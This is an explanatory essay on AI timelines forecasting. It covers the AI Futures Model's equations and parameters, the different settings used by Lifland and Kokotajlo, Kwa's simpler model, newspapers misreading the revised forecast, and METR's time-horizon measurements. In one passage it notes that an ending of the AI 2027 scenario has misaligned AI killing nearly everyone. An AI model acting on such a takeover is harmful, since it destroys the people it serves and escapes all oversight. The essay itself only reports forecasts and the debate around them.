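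Yet in one respect Lifland's intuition did better than his model, which moved closer to his own forecast once it was corrected. His median was 2030, later than either version of the model gave, because he expected the factors they left out to cause delays. After the corrections, the time horizon model gave November 2029. He may have been readier to accept changes that brought the model closer to his own view, but most of them came from Johnson and titotal. Adjusting a model's forecast by judgment is legitimate if readers can see the size of the adjustment and the reason for it, and Lifland had published both.

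Readers couldn't easily see how much judgment had gone into the model itself. In June, a commenter suggested stating this in the write-up. Lifland hesitated because he feared that people unused to this kind of forecasting would then dismiss it as useless, though he wondered whether that was just an excuse for leaving the write-up as it was. In December 2025, he and his colleagues added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

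## One model, two forecasters: the December 2025 AI Futures Model

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project released the AI Futures Model, which replaced both versions of the AI 2027 timelines model. Lifland and Kokotajlo each ran it with their own settings. The median date for an Automated Coder (AC) was late 2030 with Lifland's settings and late 2029 with Kokotajlo's. Lifland then moved his own forecast to mid 2032, while Kokotajlo kept the model's median. Both used the same equations and most of the same evidence, so the gap of about two and a half years must come from the numbers they entered and how much each trusted the result.

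### Three stages, one set of equations

The model follows the leading AI company as AI takes over its research. In the first stage, AI automates coding until the company has an AC. In the second, AI catches up with people in research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. This stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). In the third, AI improves itself without human help, reaching TED-AI and then artificial superintelligence (ASI). The project defines ASI as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

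The same equations run through all three stages. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, summarized them in a comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the forum version of the announcement. As in Biological Anchors, AI's ability depends on effective compute, $E$, the product of training compute and software efficiency:

$$E(t)=C_{\text{train}}(t)\,S(t)$$

Efficiency improves through research:

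$$\frac{dS}{dt}=R\,S^{1-\beta},\qquad R=T\times X$$

Research effort $R$ is taste $T$ times experiment throughput $X$, so a company can raise it by running more experiments or choosing better ones. Software efficiency $S$ grows at a proportional rate of $R/S^{\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets how quickly new improvements get harder to find. Lifland's median $\beta$ is about 0.315. At that value, a company that doubles its research effort once also doubles the growth rate at first, but growth is back at its old rate by the time efficiency has risen ninefold.

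Experiment throughput combines computing power for experiments, $C_{\text{exp}}$, with coding labor, $L$, which includes both people and AI:

$$X=\left(\alpha\,C_{\text{exp}}^{0.65\rho}+(1-\alpha)\,L^{0.5\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho\approx-0.155$$

The 0.5 means that a hundred times as many coders working in parallel contribute only ten times as much. Because $\rho$ is negative, coders can't fully replace computing power, and even an infinite number of them would speed up research by only a finite amount.

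During the first stage, $L$ rises as AI takes over coding tasks. The share of these tasks it can do follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute. The model uses the time horizon only to find where that curve reaches 100%. To do this, the project restates METR's trend in terms of effective compute instead of dates, then extends it until the time horizon is long enough for an AC.

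Tasks substitute for each other only weakly, so the ones AI can't yet do limit the overall gain from automation. If AI did 90% of coding tasks at no cost and human coders shared the remaining 10%, coding labor would rise about 32-fold. The discount for working in parallel reduces that to an effective 5.6-fold increase, and the fixed supply of computing power for experiments would shrink the gain further.

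For the second stage, the model assumes that a researcher whose taste is at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. An AI's taste, measured in standard deviations above the human median, rises steadily with the logarithm of effective compute. AI first replaces the researchers whose taste is worst, which raises the company's average taste only a little. The average climbs quickly once AI has better taste than the good researchers.

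Kwa doubted that the scale could extend that far. It implies that a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would have about 50 times the median researcher's taste, and no such researcher has been observed. In reply, the project cited a survey of 12 people, whose answers fit the assumption within the human range, but advised treating it with great caution.

### When self-improvement speeds up

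The third stage depends on a race between improving taste and the growing difficulty of research. Let $m$ be the number of doublings in taste that come with each doubling of effective compute. With no extra computing power or coding, taste grows as $S^{m}$ and the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to $S^{m-\beta}$. Each doubling of research speed then takes

$$b=2^{\beta/m-1}$$

times as long as the one before. If $m$ exceeds $\beta$, then $b$ is below 1 and progress keeps accelerating until it nears physical limits. The project calls this a taste-only singularity.

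With Lifland's median settings, $m$ is about 0.248 and $b$ about 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last and better taste alone isn't enough to reach ASI. The company can still get there as its computing power grows, but more slowly. Lifland is very uncertain about these settings, though, and $b$ falls below 1 in 38% of his simulations. In 17% it is below 0.7, which implies a takeoff at least as aggressive as the one in the AI 2027 scenario. A small change in either exponent can therefore determine whether the simulated company reaches ASI within months of full automation or has to wait for more chips.

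### Which numbers rest on data

The project concedes that only some of the model's parameters rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. These are some of the important ones:

| Parameter | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Current doubling time of the time horizon | METR's measurements, plus a judgment about whether the recent fast pace will last |
| How much easier each doubling gets | A theoretical argument |
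| Time horizon an AC needs | Judgment |
| Growth in computing power and staff | Projections that allow for limits on chips, investment, recruiting and energy |
| How quickly AI's taste improves | Records of how fast AI passed through the human range on other measures |
| Speed of research with unlimited coders | Estimates with a 90% range of 2 to 201 |

The first row depends on how much of the trend a forecaster chooses to count, although it looks like a measurement. Even the data on taste are indirect, since they show AI overtaking people at things other than taste.

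The second row carries over from the AI 2027 model, and so does the dispute about it. Kokotajlo has since offered a toy model of why a time horizon should grow superexponentially, which a reader restated in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement. On any task, AI starts ahead because it knows more, but people gain more from each extra hour. Suppose the AI starts one point ahead and people gain one point an hour. If AI gains $a$ points an hour, people catch up after

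$$t^*=\frac{1}{1-a}$$

hours, and $t^*$ is the AI's time horizon. As $a$ rises in equal steps from 0.5 to 0.9, the horizon goes from 2 hours to 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10. At $a=1$ people never catch up and the horizon is infinite. Steady progress in the underlying skill thus produces a horizon that shoots up at the end.

The reader, a physicist, objected that extra time brings smaller and smaller gains and that any finite mind has a ceiling. The reader's example was chess engines, which have kept improving at a steady rate for years after passing people but still have finite ratings. This example actually supports Kokotajlo's view. He defines the horizon as the point where hiring a human becomes the better choice. A person who can't beat the engine with any amount of thinking time never becomes the better choice, so the engine's horizon is infinite even though its rating is finite.

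The physicist's other point is harder to answer. An engineer who codes for a quarter of a 40-year career does ten years of coding, so an AI with a ten-year horizon would already exceed anything one person can do, and a one-month horizon might be enough in practice. If so, the AC could arrive while the trend is still exponential, and the forecast would not depend on how the trend behaves as the horizon approaches infinity.

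### The two sets of settings

In December, Lifland and Kokotajlo both used a median doubling time of 5.5 months. They disagreed about the time horizon an AC needs at 80% success, which Kokotajlo put at 3 years and Lifland at 125. The fullest comparison comes from April 2026, after both had revised their settings as described in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*:

| April 2026 setting or result | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
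|---|---|---|
| Current doubling time | 4 months | 4.5 months |
| 80% time horizon an AC needs | 1 year | 125 years |
| How quickly AI's research taste improves (slope) | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| AC date with every parameter at its median | June 2028 | November 2029 |

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked where Lifland and Kokotajlo differed, and Lifland replied by changing Kokotajlo's settings to his own one at a time. Lifland's slower doubling time moved the AC date from June to October 2028. His longer horizon requirement then moved it to December 2029, a month later than his own forecast. These two parameters account for the whole gap, and any other differences nearly cancel out.

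The two changes had very different effects for their size. Adding half a month to the doubling time delayed the forecast by four months. The required horizon is the most lopsided disagreement in the table, and multiplying it by 125 added seven doublings but delayed the forecast by only fourteen months, or two months per doubling. By that point in the simulation, doublings take much less time than they do today, partly because AI is speeding up research and partly because of the superexponential curve.

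Lifland traced the disagreement about the horizon to a few sources. Kokotajlo thinks an AC doesn't need as high a success rate. He also thinks the relevant tasks are shorter, partly because the two men count time differently when many people work in parallel. Finally, he argues that an AC only has to handle tasks up to the length at which it starts improving faster than its tasks lengthen. Lifland said he didn't fully understand this argument.

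Kwa thought that either figure, 3 years or 125, was complete overkill for automating enough coding to leave experiments and taste as the bottleneck. Kokotajlo agreed about 125 and said this was a big part of why his own setting was lower. Another commenter defended long horizons as an allowance for tacit knowledge, which is what experienced staff know about a project but nobody has written down. Tacit knowledge would justify a longer requirement than the coding alone suggests, but it isn't a reason to choose 125 years over, say, 10. Kwa also said it is unclear what a multi-year horizon means, since an AI that replaces a person on a three-year project might get the same amount of feedback from a manager or might have to do the job with less.

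Another reader argued that METR tests AI with basic tools, while a company would build better ones that break a large project into parts it can check. A lower horizon on METR's scale might then be enough. The project replied that METR had since tried other setups and become more confident in its results, but that lowering the requirement a bit would be reasonable.

After the AC, taste matters most. If Kokotajlo adopts only Lifland's slope, the time from AC to ASI rises from 1 year to 1.75. The formula for $b$ may explain why the effect is so large. In the model, $m$ is proportional to the slope, so if a slope of 2.1 corresponds to $m=0.248$, a slope of 3.0 gives about 0.35, which is above Lifland's $\beta$ of 0.315. With that $\beta$, each doubling of research speed would take about 20% more time than the last at a slope of 2.1, but about 7% less at a slope of 3.0.

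### Kokotajlo's exponential test

Kokotajlo checked how much his December forecast depended on the superexponential curve. He replaced it with a plain exponential and kept his other settings, which moved his AC date five years later, to 2034. He then changed the doubling time to about four months, the pace METR had measured for the period since companies began scaling up reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which moved the date to 2030.

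So two different readings of the data lead to almost the same year. A forecaster who treats the recent pace as a new steady trend gets 2030, while one who expects a slower pace at first, with doublings that get easier, gets late 2029. Only a forecaster who rejects both readings gets 2034.

Kokotajlo was inclined to reject the first. Companies had scaled up reinforcement learning very quickly from a low base, and he expected them to slow down once it took up most of their training compute. He also didn't treat the recent speedup as evidence for the superexponential curve, because other benchmarks had sped up too, and theory doesn't predict superexponential growth for those. He preferred the curve for theoretical reasons, so his date depended on an argument that the latest data had not strengthened much.

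He also doubted that he could change the curve without changing his other assumptions. If the trend really is exponential, a time horizon must mean something different from what he had assumed, and he would need to rethink how long a horizon an AC needs. The five-year figure shows how strongly his forecast depended on the curve with everything else held fixed, so it isn't the forecast he would make if he gave up the curve.

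Lifland's forecast depends on it even more because of his 125-year requirement. In a test on the website's starting settings, which were then Lifland's, making each doubling only 1% easier than the last put the AC in January 2040. Going from Kokotajlo's 3-year requirement to Lifland's 125 takes about 5.4 more doublings. At a steady 5.5 months each, those take two and a half years, and longer if growth in computing power has slowed by then. The superexponential curve makes this disagreement matter much less, as it did for Lifland and Jurkovic in the AI 2027 model.

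### How each man adjusted the result

Lifland's median was late 2030 in the model output and mid 2032 in his all-things-considered forecast. (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* later gave the second figure as early 2032.) He chose the later date mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. He had done the same with the AI 2027 model and was now glad he had. He trusted the new model more because the team had tested it better, so he wanted to add less time for errors.

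The total adjustment was still about as large as before, because he also allowed for shortages of training data. The model implicitly assumes that data improve in step with algorithms, but they may not if developers can't fully rely on AI-generated (synthetic) data. He gave the AC a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, and moved the date by which it was 90% likely from 2062 to 2085.

An unknown mistake could in principle make a forecast too late as easily as too early. Lifland had some evidence for expecting a later date, since corrections to the AI 2027 model had mostly moved its dates later. But that evidence comes from a single model, and the same team built the new one partly to fix those faults.

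Lifland adjusted the later milestones in the opposite direction. By January 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, his median for TED-AI was 1.5 years earlier than the model's. His median was January 2035, so the model's must have been around the middle of 2036. He thought the model's takeoff was too slow because it leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips and in automating the wider economy. He raised the chance of getting from AC to ASI within a year only from 26% to 30%, but raised the chance of doing so within three years from 43% to 60%. His adjustments cut the gap between the AC and TED-AI medians from more than five years to about two and a half.

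Kokotajlo did much of his adjusting before he saw a final number. His intuition was that the AC couldn't be more than five years away, given how far AI had come in the previous five. When the model conflicted with this intuition, he decided the intuition was probably wrong, moved to longer timelines and mostly went with the model. He didn't trust the model much, but he trusted it at least as much as any other single method.

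He then found reasons to go both later and earlier than its median. He leaned later out of caution and because current AI can't keep learning on the job and needs far more data than people do. He leaned earlier because he had private information that he expected to shorten his timelines, and because he suspected that AI could automate most AI research without fixing either weakness. A simple extrapolation of revenue also gave the early 2030s. The frontier companies were earning roughly \$20 billion a year, and if that kept growing 4.1-fold annually, it would reach \$100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031.

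In the end he kept the median but widened the distribution on both sides, a change that a reader who follows only medians would miss. He gave a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050.

When Kokotajlo went with the model over his intuition, he was still relying partly on that intuition, because it had shaped his choice of inputs, including the low horizon requirement that brings his date forward. But the model did constrain him, because it showed that his separate judgments together implied a later date than he would have guessed. In April, Lifland judged that the largest remaining difference between them, apart from the parameters, was pure "vibes". It felt natural to Kokotajlo that progress in coding agents would lead to an AC in 2027 or 2028, and it didn't to Lifland.

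### Where the five-year shift came from

The project compared the new model with the time horizon version of the AI 2027 model, using Lifland's median parameters and the older milestone, the superhuman coder (SC). The old model gave January 2027 with superexponential growth and September 2028 with exponential growth. The new one gave December 2031. Since Lifland's median settings in the new model are superexponential, the closer comparison is with January 2027, a shift of about five years. The project divides it up as follows:

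| Change | Effect on the SC date |
|---|---|
| AI helps research less before coding is fully automated | about 2 years later |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon | about 1 year later |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year later |
| Computing power for experiments now limits software progress | about 1 year later |

The two years in the first row reflect a conceptual error and an overestimate in the old model. The model implicitly assumed that if AI permanently doubled the pace of software research, efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. In the new equations, the extra growth fades as discoveries get harder. The old model also overestimated how much AI would speed up research in the years before an SC. About half of that overestimate came from the coding error in the speedup formula, and the other half came from a more optimistic method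 of interpolating between the present and an SC.

Only 0.6 years in the breakdown comes from a specific new measurement, which showed that AI's 80% time horizon had grown more slowly than Lifland's earlier settings implied. That figure leaves out some contrary evidence, because Claude Opus 4.5 had just done well at the 50% horizon and the model uses only 80% horizons. Some newer information may also have lowered the projections for computing power and staff. But the project says its views changed more because of improvements to the model than because of new evidence.

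So most of the five-year shift is not evidence that AI had slowed down. A forecaster who had never used the old model would have had no reason to move their forecast by nearly that much. The comparison also starts from the original April 2025 code, so the shift includes the effect of correcting the formula error, which the project had already done by that summer.

The forecasters' beliefs changed less than the model's forecasts did. Lifland went from 2030 for an SC to mid 2032 for an AC. An AC is a slightly easier milestone, so on a matching definition his forecast moved by somewhat more than two years. Kokotajlo told a reader that his had moved roughly from 2027 to 2029. Neither had fully adopted the old model's dates, so correcting its errors changed their forecasts less.

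### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa found the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters, hard to follow and too sensitive to a few choices. By his account, the parameter for how much easier each doubling of the time horizon gets could alone move the forecast date for AC from 2028 to 2049. He doubted that anyone could estimate it precisely, since time horizons have no clear meaning for tasks that take years.

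In February 2026 he published an alternative with eight parameters, which had taken him about 15 hours. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* gives its two equations:

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha}C^{\zeta}S^{1-\beta},\qquad f=\sigma\big(v(\ln CS-\ln E_{50})\big)$$

$S$ is again software efficiency and $C$ is computing power, but $L$ now stands for human labor alone. The fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do is $f$, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that approaches 1 without reaching it. $E_{50}$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. As AI takes over tasks, people move to the remaining ones, so each remaining task gets twice as much labor at $f=0.5$ and a hundred times as much at $f=0.99$. The exponent $\alpha$ reduces how much this extra labor speeds up research. With $\alpha$ around 0.2, near the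 middle of Kwa's range, a hundredfold increase in labor speeds up research by a factor of only about 2.5.

Kwa assumed that AI never automates everything, that the remaining human tasks can't be avoided, and that ability doesn't grow superexponentially, which all push the date later. He also left out research taste as a separate skill, so his model can't describe an intelligence explosion driven by it. However, in his equations unlimited computing power could speed up research without limit, which pushes the date earlier.

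The parameter $v$ sets how much more effective compute AI needs to take over more of the work. Kwa put $1/v$ between 1.5 and 4.2. In January 2026, he estimated, AI could do 25–50% of the tasks, software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold. Starting from 37.5% and holding that combined growth of 13-fold a year constant gives a rough idea of the wait for 99%:

| $1/v$ | Growth in effective compute needed | Time at a constant 13-fold a year | Date |
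|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2,100-fold | 3.0 years | Start of 2029 |
| 2.85 | 2.1 million-fold | 5.7 years | Autumn 2031 |
| 4.2 | 2.1 billion-fold | 8.4 years | Spring 2034 |

In the full model, automation speeds up research, improvements become harder to find, and computing power and staff grow more slowly after 2029. Its median for more than 99% automation is late 2032 (mid 2032 elsewhere in the same note), near the middle row. Most simulations reach 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it.

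Kwa's date is close to Lifland's adjusted date for an AC, although Kwa's milestone covers research as well as coding and leaves the last 1% to people. The match is some evidence that a date in the early 2030s doesn't require superexponential time horizons, since Kwa's model doesn't use time horizons. But the two forecasts aren't fully independent, because Kwa built on the AI Futures Model and took his parameters from other timelines models and from informally asking people. He also couldn't test the equations against the past, because AI had automated too little research for its effect to show.

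Kwa put little weight on the exact year. Lifland thought the model gave an implausibly high probability to 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa agreed that his own views were more uncertain than its output. Leaving out the disputed parameter had narrowed the range of dates, but the S-shaped curve depended on another uncertain assumption. Kwa had to assume that the last tasks will be about as easy to automate, per unit of progress, as the ones AI is taking over now, while long-timelines forecasters such as Erdil expect them to be much harder.

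## How the longer forecast was reported and misread

Within about a week of the new model's release, newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had gone back on his prediction. He had moved his forecast later, but by much less than they said, and he had been saying so publicly for months.

### From a November post to the January headlines

In November 2025 Kokotajlo agreed in a post that things were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". He added that the group's timelines had been longer than 2027 when it published the scenario and were now a bit longer still. His own date was "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

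Anyone who had followed him closely already knew most of this. In May he had told Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, that he expected the date to be more like 2028, although the New York Times ran the interview under a headline about "The Forecast for 2027". FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) had also reported that his median was moving from 2028 to 2029.

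The November post still drew criticism. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, argued that people who call something AI 2027 and now say 2030 should change the branding. Other critics included Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had earlier called the scenario a work of fiction.

In early January, soon after the AI Futures Model came out, the Guardian ran a story headlined "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Other outlets followed. On 7 January, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described a "Leading AI Doomsayer" as rethinking the date of humanity's end. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) gave the new date as 2030, and the business magazine Inc. gave 2034.

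The Inc. article, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), begins with the claim that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. The scenario contains no such event. Filan (2026) went through the plot with Lifland in *50*, an episode of the AXRP podcast. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and in only one of the two endings does AI kill nearly everyone, in 2030. That ending was also more specific than the authors' beliefs. Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%, and many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario.

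### What the articles got wrong

The AI Futures Project replied on 27 January 2026. It complained that Inc., the Guardian and the Daily Mirror had implied that the authors were confident of a 2027 date. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 at the time.

The project also objected that several outlets had compared a mode with a median. The scenario showed roughly the authors' most likely year. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared that year with the new model's output, and the Post also compared it with Kokotajlo's new medians. Because a mode usually falls earlier than a median, such a comparison shows a delay even if the forecaster's probabilities have not changed. In Kokotajlo's case, the mistake added about a year to the apparent delay.

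The model's website opened with Lifland's settings, but the same four newspapers presented the resulting dates as Kokotajlo's. This confusion could add to the error, because the two men's medians for AGI were about four years apart that January. The date of 2034 in the Inc. article probably came from the website too, although the project's list doesn't mention Inc. under this heading. That date wasn't Lifland's own forecast either, since he told Filan that his median for superintelligence was probably 2036.

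The table compares the shift Inc. reported with the model's shift and with the changes in what the two men believed. AGI here means TED-AI.

| Whose date | Milestone | Statistic | April 2025 | January 2026 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's, according to Inc. | Superintelligence | Date in the scenario, then apparently the website's default | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |
| Model with Lifland's settings | Superhuman coder | Output with median parameters | January 2027 | December 2031 | 5 years |
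| Kokotajlo's | AGI | Median | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's | AGI | Mode | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | 1 to 2 years |
| Lifland's | AGI | Median | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |
| Lifland's | Full automation of coding | Median | 2030 (SC) | Mid 2032 (AC) | At least 2 years |

(Where a forecaster named only a year, the shift counts from the middle of it. The last row's shift is a minimum because an AC is an easier milestone than an SC.)

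The reported shift is nearly three times as large as the change in Kokotajlo's median. The stories were about Kokotajlo, but Lifland's AGI forecast had moved further. Lifland made the change sound smaller when he told Filan that he had moved his dates back by "one to three years or something like that".

A median also doesn't show how much probability remains on early dates. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. (Filan published the interview in August 2026, but both men's figures date from the winter.) A reader who had just learned that Kokotajlo had pushed back his doomsday forecast would have been unlikely to guess that he still saw a one-in-five chance of AGI within two years.

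### A model run is not a median

The reply also distinguishes two dates that are easy to confuse. One comes from running the model once with every parameter set to its median. The other is the median result of thousands of runs with randomly drawn parameters. The AI Futures Project warns that the two dates are sometimes quite different.

An invented example shows why. Suppose the wait for an Automated Coder is equally likely to be 2, 5 or 20 years. The further wait for AGI is equally likely to be 6 months, 1 year or 10 years, whatever the first wait turns out to be. With both waits at their medians, AGI is 5 + 1 = 6 years away. But there are nine equally likely combinations:

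| | 6 months more | 1 year more | 10 years more |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder in 2 years** | 2.5 | 3 | 12 |
| **Coder in 5 years** | 5.5 | 6 | 15 |
| **Coder in 20 years** | 20.5 | 21 | 30 |

The middle value of the nine is 12. A long delay in either stage raises the total much more than a short one lowers it. Someone who compared the 6 in one announcement with the 12 in the next would report a six-year delay, even though the forecaster's beliefs hadn't changed.

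Lifland's real forecasts have the same feature. His median was 2032 for an AC and 2035 for AGI, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. Subtracting the first date from the second gives about three years, more than twice his own estimate of how long the second stage takes.

### The authors' share of the confusion

The project admitted that comparing its old mode with its new median was a "tricky" error to avoid, because it had not reported its new mode or its old medians very prominently. In April 2025, a footnote on the scenario's front page said that the authors' medians were somewhat later than the story's dates, which were roughly their mode. But Kokotajlo recalled in a comment on *analyzing a critique of the ai 2027 timeline forecasts* that the footnote probably didn't give his own median of 2028. The accompanying timelines forecast gave Lifland's and Jurkovic's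 medians, because they had written it. Readers had to find Kokotajlo's elsewhere, such as in Astral Codex Ten's launch post, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

The December announcement was also unclear about what had shifted. The AI Futures Project wrote that its improvements had produced "a roughly 3-5 year shift in our median for full coding automation". Later in the post, it said that its detailed comparison of the old and new models used only Lifland's parameters. A reader would naturally take "our median" to mean what the authors believed, but the 3–5 years was the change in a model's output. The authors' own dates for coding had moved by around two years, so a journalist who quoted the sentence accurately would still have overstated the shift in their views.

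The scenario's timeline was shorter than Kokotajlo's median mostly because the scenario took so long to write. The group began drafting in early 2024, when his median was 2027, and had a full draft by December. It then spent months editing, and in February 2025 he moved his median to 2028. He said it was too late by then to rewrite the whole story so that events happened a year later. Lifland similarly told Filan that the team could change its figures for computing power fairly easily, but that moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work.

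That explains why the plot stayed in 2027, and it is reasonable to set a story in the year its authors consider most likely. But it doesn't explain why Kokotajlo's median was so hard to find, when one sentence at the top of the page could have stated it. Almost a million people visited the site in the first few weeks, by the project's own count, and probably far more of them remembered the title than read the footnote.

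### The argument over the title

Kokotajlo had wanted a title with the year in it because he saw the project as the sequel to "What 2026 Looks Like", a post he wrote in 2021 that had held up well. By the time the team surveyed its members, colleagues had persuaded him that the title should be short and include the year. His first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", followed by "Crunchtime 2027" and "What Superintelligence Looks Like". In hindsight, he thought only the last of these would have been better than AI 2027. Another participant pointed out that this title came with the web address superintelligence2027.com, which also included the year.

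Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for over two decades, accused Kokotajlo and his coauthors of "sacrificing credibility come 2027" for short-term attention and hurting others trying to raise the same alarm. He had said nothing at the time because he didn't expect them to listen. Kokotajlo replied that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early on for advice and would probably have chosen another title if he had objected. Yudkowsky acknowledged that staying silent may have been a mistake.

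Others defended the title. Habryka, the moderator of the 2023 debate, argued that people who believe AI is coming that soon should say so loudly, so that others can act and events can prove them wrong. Another commenter thought no other title would have attracted as much attention. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who considered the authors' timelines too aggressive, doubted that the title mattered much. He reasoned that if AI had plainly stopped looking like a normal technology by the end of 2027, nobody would hold the title against the authors, and if it hadn't, calling the scenario AI 2029 wouldn't have helped.

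Barak's argument concerns the authors' reputation after 2027, but the title caused trouble a year before 2027 began because it gave reporters a starting date from which to measure a delay. Reporters would have been less tempted to do this if the title had no year, but they still could have, because the story dates its events month by month.

In mid-2025, a forum commenter raised an objection that is harder to answer. The commenter argued that most people can't do much with a 10% chance of catastrophe and hear it either as "it's not going to happen" or as a guarantee. If so, most readers will take a vivid story set in one year as a prediction for that year, despite any caveats in the footnotes. When the year passes quietly, they may dismiss other warnings about AI that their authors consider more likely. The January coverage fits the first half of that argument, since the press reported a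 most likely year as a certainty.

Lifland told Filan that the title was one reason so many readers concentrated on the date, more than the team had anticipated. He thought many of them had moved in the right direction, toward believing that AGI could come quickly, but that others fixed on 2027 exactly or were annoyed that it wasn't the team's median. The team had included a second, happier ending partly because it feared that a single ending would make it look more confident than it was. Both endings follow the same story through most of 2027, so they could show uncertainty about the outcome but not about the date.

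### What the authors and the newspapers did next

The AI Futures Project added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the scenario's foreword and made Kokotajlo's settings the default on the model's website. The original page said its dates came from Lifland's settings, which Lifland told Filan were shown first because he was the model's first author. Journalists attributed the dates to Kokotajlo anyway, presumably because he was better known, so the project decided it was simpler to show the numbers people expected. The change makes it harder to confuse the two men's numbers, but a visitor can still mistake a model's output for a forecaster's belief.

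The reply included a table that listed modes, medians and model outputs separately for each milestone, and a history of both men's AGI medians, both of which had been missing in April. A reader suggested also adopting fixed verbal labels for probabilities, as intelligence analysts do, so that a word like "likely" always covers the same range. Such labels might have helped correct the impression that 2027 was a confident prediction, but they would not have helped a reporter who compared a mode with a median, because both are years rather than probabilities.

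Kokotajlo was reluctant to rename the scenario. He called it an expensive way to draw attention to something the authors had said from the beginning, but conceded that they might have to "suck it up and do it". He preferred to publish several scenarios, including an "AI 2032" built around Lifland's median, because any single scenario would fall out of date as the group's views changed. By August 2026, the project's newest work, AI 2040, still had a year in its title.

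The project also wrote to the contact address of each publication. Only one answered, and it denied that anything in its article was wrong. A commenter on the reply suggested writing directly to the reporters and their editors, which might have worked better.

### What a report of a revision has to state

A report of a revised forecast has to name the forecaster, the milestone and the statistic, and all three have to be the same for the old and new forecasts. It also has to say whether the dates are a model's output or someone's considered belief. It has to explain the change too, because readers will otherwise assume that a later date means AI has slowed down.

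A news story could report all of this in two sentences. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks moved from 2028 to December 2030, and his group attributes the change more to a better forecasting model than to new evidence. He still sees about a 20% chance of it arriving by the end of 2027.

Such a report should also give the date of each forecast, because forecasts go out of date quickly. In April 2026, three months after the headlines about a delay, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028.

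## Opposite readings of the same progress measurements, 2025 to August 2026

METR's time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but in 2025 the results for recent models suggested a doubling time closer to four months. In a forum discussion that year, Lifland said that how forecasters should respond depended on their existing forecasts. He thought Kokotajlo, who had given AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2027, should go a bit lower, and that he himself should stay at about 20–25%. He thought anyone at 10% or less should probably go up.

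The advice makes sense because "later than 2027" covers both 2032 and 2060, as in the earlier example with three hypotheses. Someone at 50% expected even faster progress than this, while someone at 10% probably expected the old pace or a plateau.

Even if horizons double every four months, AGI in 2027 is a stretch unless the doublings themselves speed up, which is why that pace could disappoint some forecasters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. Reaching a working month of 167 hours takes 7.4 more doublings, which would end in mid-2029 at seven months each and in August 2027 at four. An AI with that horizon would complete month-long software tasks only half the time, which is still well short of AGI.

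### From tasks to a trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of METR's task suite, which had 170 tasks. Most of those longer than a minute came from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems. METR pays professionals to attempt each task, discards the failed attempts and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If it has no usable times, an expert estimates the length.

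AI models then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a success curve for each model. METR groups similar tasks into families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 20 counts as about 4.5 tasks. To get error bars, it redraws families, tasks and attempts at random many times and refits the curve each time. It then plots each leading model's horizon, on a logarithmic scale, against the model's release date. The slope of the fitted line gives the doubling time.

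METR doesn't use release dates to estimate time horizons, so the exponential growth is a finding about the models rather than an assumption of the method, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They don't dispute the growth, but they do dispute using the time a task takes people as the scale for measuring it. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are barely harder for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

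That may have exaggerated progress in 2024, when the leading models crossed this flat stretch, but it can't explain the progress that followed. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 40 minutes in December 2024, according to Lee, and 14 months later Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. That is a doubling every three and a half months, in a range where the measurement works reasonably well.

In January 2026 METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its estimates, with 228 tasks. The long-run doubling time stayed the same, but the recent one got shorter:

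| Models released | First version | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

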